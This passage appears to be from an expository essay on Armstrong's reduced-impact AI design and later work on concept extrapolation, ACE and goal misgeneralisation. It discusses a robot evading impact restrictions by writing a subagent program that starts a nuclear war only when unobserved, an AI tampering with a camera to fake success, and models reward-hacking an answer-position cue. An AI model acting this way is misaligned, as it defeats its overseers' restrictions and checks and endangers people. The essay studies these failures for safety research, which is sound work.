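The third outcome is the dangerous one, and it depends on a definition that Armstrong himself doubted in *Grue, bleen, and natural categories*. He thought the danger would come from a lack of optimisation pressure, with nothing pushing the robot toward either good or bad behaviour. That is right if Bob doesn't care what happens when Alice is on. But if Bob wants the correct coordinate in that case too, it has a reason to look for gaps in the restrictions, because a more ruthless robot would do the job more reliably.

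A robot that refuses to aim fits the second outcome fairly well, but two robots that sabotage each other don't fit any of the three. The sabotage could happen even if every permitted variable were natural and met the no-decomposition conditions, because it follows from a penalty on the asteroid's fate.

### A robot that writes another program

Another reader asked whether Bob's robot could build another agent that would take high-impact actions to get the right coordinate, but only if Alice was on. The robot would achieve its own goal whether or not Alice was on, because it would only have to build the agent. *The president didn't die* describes a similar problem, in which an AI that mustn't react to a fact builds a second AI to react to it. The reader's objection is that this problem could recur one level further down.

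Armstrong replied that the design was meant to make statements like "only if Alice is on" impossible. The reader then suggested the variable "the robot has created an agent with source code S". S is a fixed string, and the robot's decision to write it need not depend on Alice. But when the program S runs, it can still check whether Alice is on.

This variable seems to pass the tests. If the robot is equally likely to write S whether Alice is on or off, the probability swing is 1. If people can read the robot's files equally well in both cases, the naturalness measure is 0. Suppose S sets the y-coordinate correctly, then does nothing if Alice is off but starts a nuclear war if Alice is on. Bob's penalty covers only the case where Alice is off, so it gives Bob no reason to avoid S.

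Armstrong called the variable unnatural because a later war would be evidence about it only if Alice was on. But the sample fixed at switch-on can't include that war. It might include clues about what the robot will write, such as parts of Bob's program. These clues could be evidence about S in the same way whether Alice is on or off, so they would not make the variable unnatural.

The designers could count later events after all, although that would let Bob tamper with the evidence again. Even then, the test would catch only some dangerous programs. Suppose Alice is equally likely to be on or off, the robot is almost certain to write S, and the chance of war is 0.001 unless S is active and Alice is on. If people's only evidence is whether a war happens, the scores are:

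| Chance that S starts a war if Alice is on | Naturalness measure for "the robot has written S" |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 20 |
| 0.1 | About 1.1 |

A limit of 5 would exclude the first program but permit the second, which is still extremely dangerous. A limit of 1 would exclude both, but also "the y-coordinate is right", which scored 4.04 when people relied on the observatory's report. Armstrong's reply therefore doesn't solve the problem. It doesn't apply if the evidence is fixed at switch-on, and if later evidence is included, a limit strict enough to exclude the second program could also exclude Bob's task.

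### Why allow the asteroid but not the laser?

The argument about later evidence also caused a problem for Bob's own task, so a comment in the exchange rules out the variable "the asteroid is destroyed by a laser". It allows "the asteroid hits the Earth", because a correct shot reduces that risk only about tenfold. It also argues that Bob will choose this variable to define and extend reduced impact.

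But this applies a different test to each variable. The laser variable fails because of what it reveals about the y-coordinate, while the asteroid variable passes because its probability doesn't change too much. An asteroid strike also reveals more about the y-coordinate when Alice is on. In the example, a strike makes the odds that the y-coordinate is right ten times lower when Alice is on, but changes them by less than 0.1% when Alice is off. If this kind of dependence rules out the laser variable, it should rule out the asteroid variable too.

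The hundredfold limit does separate them, so the comment reaches the right answer, though the argument about evidence isn't what justifies it.

The claim about Bob's choice is also doubtful. Bob wants a reduced impact if Alice is off, but nothing in its instructions makes it want the same restraint if Alice is on. The restrictions are supposed to make the restraint carry over whether Bob wants this or not. Choosing the asteroid variable also doesn't make the robot aim. With a penalty weight of 100, aiming with Alice on would score about −98 for a robot that counted laser hits and about −80 for one that counted asteroid strikes, so neither would aim.

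### Could the swing limit exclude S?

The same comment suggests judging S by how much it changes the probability of a nuclear war. That measure is closer to the real danger, but the design limits the variables in the robot's goals, not everything the robot causes.

If Bob plans for the robot to write the first version of S, the probability of war rises from 0.001 with Alice off to 0.9 with Alice on. The ratio is 900, which breaks the hundredfold limit, so Bob can't use "nuclear war" in the robot's utility function, even though that variable could make the robot avoid a war. But "the robot has written S" still has a ratio of 1, so he can use it to reward the robot for writing the program.

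A better rule would give Bob a fixed list of variables and require their probabilities to stay within the limit whatever Bob or its subagents do. This rule would exclude the first version of S even if another robot wrote it. The second version would raise the probability of war from 0.001 to 0.1, exactly a hundredfold, so the designers would need a stricter limit for wars.

The designers could also extend the restriction on goals to every agent the robot creates. S would then break the rule, because it acts differently depending on Alice. But they would need to define which programs count as agents, which is also what made it hard to ban subagents. Armstrong (2016) returned to the subject with a preliminary analysis in *Tackling the subagent problem*.

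The imaginary judge from *High impact from low impact, continued* would suit this case better than the naturalness test, because the judge could inspect S itself instead of waiting for evidence of what S had done. If the robot wrote S later, the judge would have to read the robot's output as well as Bob's. It would also have to recognise less obvious instructions, such as a command to act when a particular power cable got warm.

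## Has a concept been made to carry over to an untested case?

Bob's goals make the robot careful only if Alice is off, but the robot must also stay careful when Alice is on, and it has no examples of that case. Armstrong used thought experiments to argue that this would work. Researchers, including Armstrong, have since tested parts of the idea separately. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli tried a side-effect penalty on agents that could only move around two small grids, and others have tested whether a learned concept carries over to new cases. None of these experiments implements the whole design, in which one AI writes another's utility function using variables that have passed the naturalness and swing tests.

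### From a formula to a list of candidates

Armstrong later returned to the problem at the company Aligned AI, under the name concept extrapolation. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define this as taking a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context and extending it safely to a more general one. This is needed when the world changes and the old features no longer fit it, which they call model splintering.

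Armstrong explained the approach in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In his example, an AI is rewarded for pictures of smiling people, which all have the word "happy" written on them, while pictures of unsmiling people have the word "sad". The AI has no need to distinguish the face from the word until it learns to change the text. It could then earn its reward by writing "happy" under a miserable face. Armstrong wants the AI to notice that the two features no longer always occur together, and to propose both "smiling face" and "the word happy" as possible meanings of its reward.

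In 2015, Armstrong wanted a formula that would reject bad variables before Bob used them. In the newer approach, the AI generates several extensions of a concept, and a later step chooses among them or combines them. Armstrong thinks the harder part is generating the right extension. Asking a person to choose is a stopgap for present systems, and he doesn't expect it to work in the long run.

He also doesn't think a concept always has a unique extension. The concept of energy had one clear successor when relativity replaced Newton's physics, but the old idea of temperature has two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. If several extensions remain, the AI could look for an outcome that scores reasonably well on all of them, for example by adding the logarithms of the scores. Suppose one plan scores 100 on the first extension and 1 on the second, while another scores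 30 on both. The second plan has the higher sum of logarithms, 6.8 against 4.6, even though its total score is lower.

This fails if two extensions are exact opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined somebody who wants a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards. After the switch, no outcome satisfies both this grue-like value and the ordinary wish for a high balance. Armstrong said he would ignore "grue and bleen" extensions unless there was some evidence for the reversal. He suggested penalising complicated extensions, using people's opinions about how their values should change, or programming in a rule against pointless reversals.

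Armstrong also hoped that the odd extensions would cancel out, because for each one that reverses a value there is another that doubles it. But if the normal value is 1, the reversed and doubled values are −1 and 2, which average 0.5 rather than 1. The new approach therefore still needs a way to tell natural extensions from rigged ones and give the natural ones more weight, which Armstrong agreed was just like the problem of induction.

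### Two features that always agree

To test whether a concept carries over, researchers train a model on data in which two features always agree, then test it on data in which they sometimes don't. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) uses several such datasets. In one, every training photograph shows either a waterbird on water or a land bird on land, but some of the test photographs show a waterbird on land or a land bird on water. A classifier that has learned to recognise either water or waterbirds will label every training photograph correctly.

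The bird and the background are related in the same way as a variable and its rigged twin. Let X mean that the bird matches its background. The background is water if the bird is a waterbird and X is true, or if the bird is a land bird and X is false. Each is therefore the other's rigged twin. Since X is true throughout training, the training data cannot distinguish them.

Armstrong's 2015 measure wouldn't distinguish them either. Suppose all four combinations start out equally likely, half of the evidence comes from glimpses of the bird and half from glimpses of the background, and each glimpse is right 90% of the time. Both variables then score about 9.7. This is reasonable, because both concepts are ordinary and only people's purposes make one of them the right answer. In another respect, though, the task is easier than Bob's, because both features are visible in the photograph, while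 no sensor detects "war if Alice is on, peace if Alice is off".

When an agent learns the wrong goal in this way but remains capable, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation. The standard example, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses, comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent was trained to collect a coin in a platform game called CoinRun, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still get past the obstacles, but it often missed the coin and went to the end.

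Making agents more capable doesn't remove the ambiguity about which goal they have learned. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), an agent that stays capable when its environment changes must have learned how that environment works, but it may still have learned a goal that matches the intended one only in training. The paper also proves that training in any environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

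### Armstrong's CoinRun experiment

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this problem without giving the agent any rewards in the new levels. They first trained an ordinary agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Their own agent used ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), which was then proprietary. This agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two possible goals: getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end.

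The researchers then tried two ways of using these goals. In one, the agent maximised the average of the two. In the other, a person looked at two images, one showing success by each goal, and picked the right one. The agent then practised in the new levels for 100,000 steps, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Information about the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
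|---|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | None | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | None | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both goals | Images without rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, goal chosen by a person | Images without rewards, and one choice | 71.70% |

The random agent shows how often an agent gets the coin just by passing it. The ordinary agent did only slightly better, perhaps because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, while the ACE agent went back for it.

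There were too many test levels for luck in choosing them to explain these differences. Extra training probably explains little of them, since the ordinary agent had already trained for 200 million steps. Averaging the two goals achieved half of the improvement over the ordinary agent, without anyone specifying which goal was right. But the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", claims too much, since even the best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels.

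### How selective disagreement works

Daniels and colleagues describe a version of ACE for classifiers. It uses labelled examples from training and unlabelled examples from the new case. For the bird photographs, it works like this:

1. Train two classifiers to label the training photographs correctly.
2. Show both of them a batch of new photographs without labels. For each photograph, calculate how likely the first classifier is to answer "land bird" while the second answers "waterbird", and how likely they are to give the opposite pair of answers.
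3. Select the photographs on which each kind of disagreement is most likely. The number selected depends on the smallest share of mismatched photographs that the researchers assume the new data contain.
4. Train the classifiers to disagree more confidently on the selected photographs, and leave the rest alone.

Training on the labelled photographs continues throughout, so the two classifiers can't disagree about those. The assumed share starts at zero and rises gradually.

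Suppose there are 100 new photographs and the researchers assume that at least 5 belong to each kind of mismatch. If the first classifier gives one photograph a 70% chance of showing a land bird, and the second gives it an 80% chance of showing a waterbird, the chance of that disagreement is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If this is among the five highest values, the photograph adds the following penalty, where p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities:

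−log p₁(land bird) − log p₂(waterbird)

Here this is about 0.58, and it falls to zero as both classifiers become certain of their different answers.

Two earlier methods also train classifiers to disagree, but they don't select which photographs the classifiers should disagree on. D-BAT pushes them to disagree on every new photograph, so it would penalise a correct pair, in which one classifier recognises birds and the other backgrounds, whenever a bird matched its background. DivDis makes the two sets of answers statistically independent. If 80% of the birds are land birds and 80% of the backgrounds are land, independence requires 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the photographs to be mismatched. If only 10% are mismatched, DivDis also penalises the correct pair. Daniels and colleagues prove that ACE gives the correct pair no penalty as long as the researchers don't overestimate the share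 of either kind of mismatch.

Across six datasets of images, text and simple points on a grid, all with features that agreed perfectly in training, ACE matched or beat the earlier methods. The researchers also used a version of the bird dataset in which some training photographs do break the pattern. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Birds | Backgrounds | Birds, in the worst group |
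|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, assuming at least 10% mismatches | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, assuming at least 50% mismatches | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

The two ACE rows show how much the assumption matters. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying a range of values and choosing the highest one that doesn't noticeably worsen the results on held-out data. They admit their rule for choosing is somewhat ad hoc, and they set its threshold using the correct answers, which nobody would have in a real application.

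Their last experiment is closer to AI safety because it concerns an AI that may tamper with the measurements people use to check its work, for example by making a camera show a diamond that someone has stolen. "The measurements look good" and "the diamond is safe" always agreed in the trusted data, but about 10% of cases in the untrusted data were false positives. The best existing method scored 0.985 at telling real successes from fake ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and ACE scored within 0.01 of that. On a second dataset, of generated stories, ACE did much better than the simple baselines, but the existing method was still the best.

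The existing method learns from cases where some measurements contradict each other. ACE doesn't need those cases, so it might still work against an AI that always tampers successfully. This would help in the asteroid scheme if an AI tampered with the laser's sensors.

### What the unlabelled examples supply

Unlike Bob, ACE has unlabelled examples from the new case, and these serve much of the purpose that Armstrong intended for the naturalness test.

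In the AXRP interview he illustrates this with pictures of one digit above another. Every training picture shows either two zeros or two ones. People see the top digit and the bottom digit as the two features, but each curve of each digit also predicts the label perfectly. If the new pictures show a zero above a one, the useful features are the two digits, but if they join the left half of a zero to the right half of a one, the useful features are the halves. Even without labels, the new pictures show which features can vary separately.

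For Bob, this would mean observing the world with Alice switched on before finishing the robot's goals. Rehearsals could provide some observations, but both AIs would be running before anyone knew whether their robots were safe, and no rehearsal could show what happens after a real deflection.

In an independent study, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that methods of this type depend heavily on the unlabelled examples. They tested DivDis and D-BAT, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the share of mismatches moved away from each method's best value. The type of neural network and its earlier training also mattered, and the second-best choice lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. By changing the unlabelled data, they could make either of two networks succeed while the other did no better than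 guessing. Training more than two classifiers did not meaningfully improve the results. ACE tolerates different shares of mismatches, but it may still depend on the choice of network.

ACE's penalty also fails to rule out rigged concepts. Suppose a new camera prints the date on every new photograph. One classifier could learn to recognise waterbirds, while the other learned to give the same answers on undated photographs and the opposite answers on dated ones. Both would label the training photographs correctly and disagree confidently on the new ones. If the new photographs included enough birds of each type, this pair would get the same perfect score as a pair that had learned birds and backgrounds. In practice, networks may find the background easier to learn than this rule, but the method doesn't guarantee it. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers may learn to disagree because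 of unrelated features. In the asteroid scheme, any sign that Alice was on could play the same role as the date.

### Training where the goals differ

A more direct remedy is to train the agent on situations where the two goals require different behaviour. In the original CoinRun experiments, agents ignored the coin less often when the researchers placed it randomly in more of the training levels.

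Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few such situations may not be enough. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in one training maze in 1,000, and the reward in each maze is between 0 and 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 reward per maze on average, so ordinary training may never correct it.

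Abdel Sadek and colleagues' alternative uses regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result in a given maze. A second program looks for the mazes where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the program keeps moving the cheese away from the corner. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its result in deployment will be within that margin of the best possible result, however the mix of mazes changes. In their experiments, the available versions of this method were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes failed.

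The proof assumes that designers can train the agent in the mazes where the goals differ and reward it correctly there. It therefore doesn't apply to Bob's robot, because if the designers could reward the robot correctly when Alice is on, they would already have the definition of good behaviour that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict how a goal will carry over rather than change how it does. The researchers train agents to seek one object, or first one object and then another, then have them choose between two objects in an unfamiliar environment. A model with few parameters fits the agents' choices well. Designers could use such predictions as a warning. However, the experiment covers only simple choices between objects, and a robot's restraint would be much harder to predict.

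Language models have the same problem. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every training answer was true, but the models learned to prefer position A, and this preference also affected their answers to types of question they had not trained on. Further training with the correct answers in different positions reversed the change, but unevenly.

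### A goal in words

A classifier has no goals, and the CoinRun agents learned theirs from rewards. Bob would write the robot's utility function explicitly. If the robot maximised that function, it couldn't confuse the coin with the end of the level, because the function would specify which one counted. The remaining dangers would be that the meaning of a variable in the function changed, or that the robot did something harmful without affecting any of the variables.

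Present-day language-model agents are in between, because people can give them a written goal, but it is in ordinary language and the agents' earlier training also influences what they do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent that had to reach a goal on a grid, with its task described in the prompt. The agent reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. But keys also influenced it when they were useless, including on a grid with no door and on a grid with two equally good routes, one of which had a key on it. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the written goal didn't always override this association.

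If Bob were a language model and gave the robot an instruction such as "set the y-coordinate and don't disturb anything else", the 2015 tests would be hard to apply, because they require a list of variables with probabilities and the instruction doesn't provide one.
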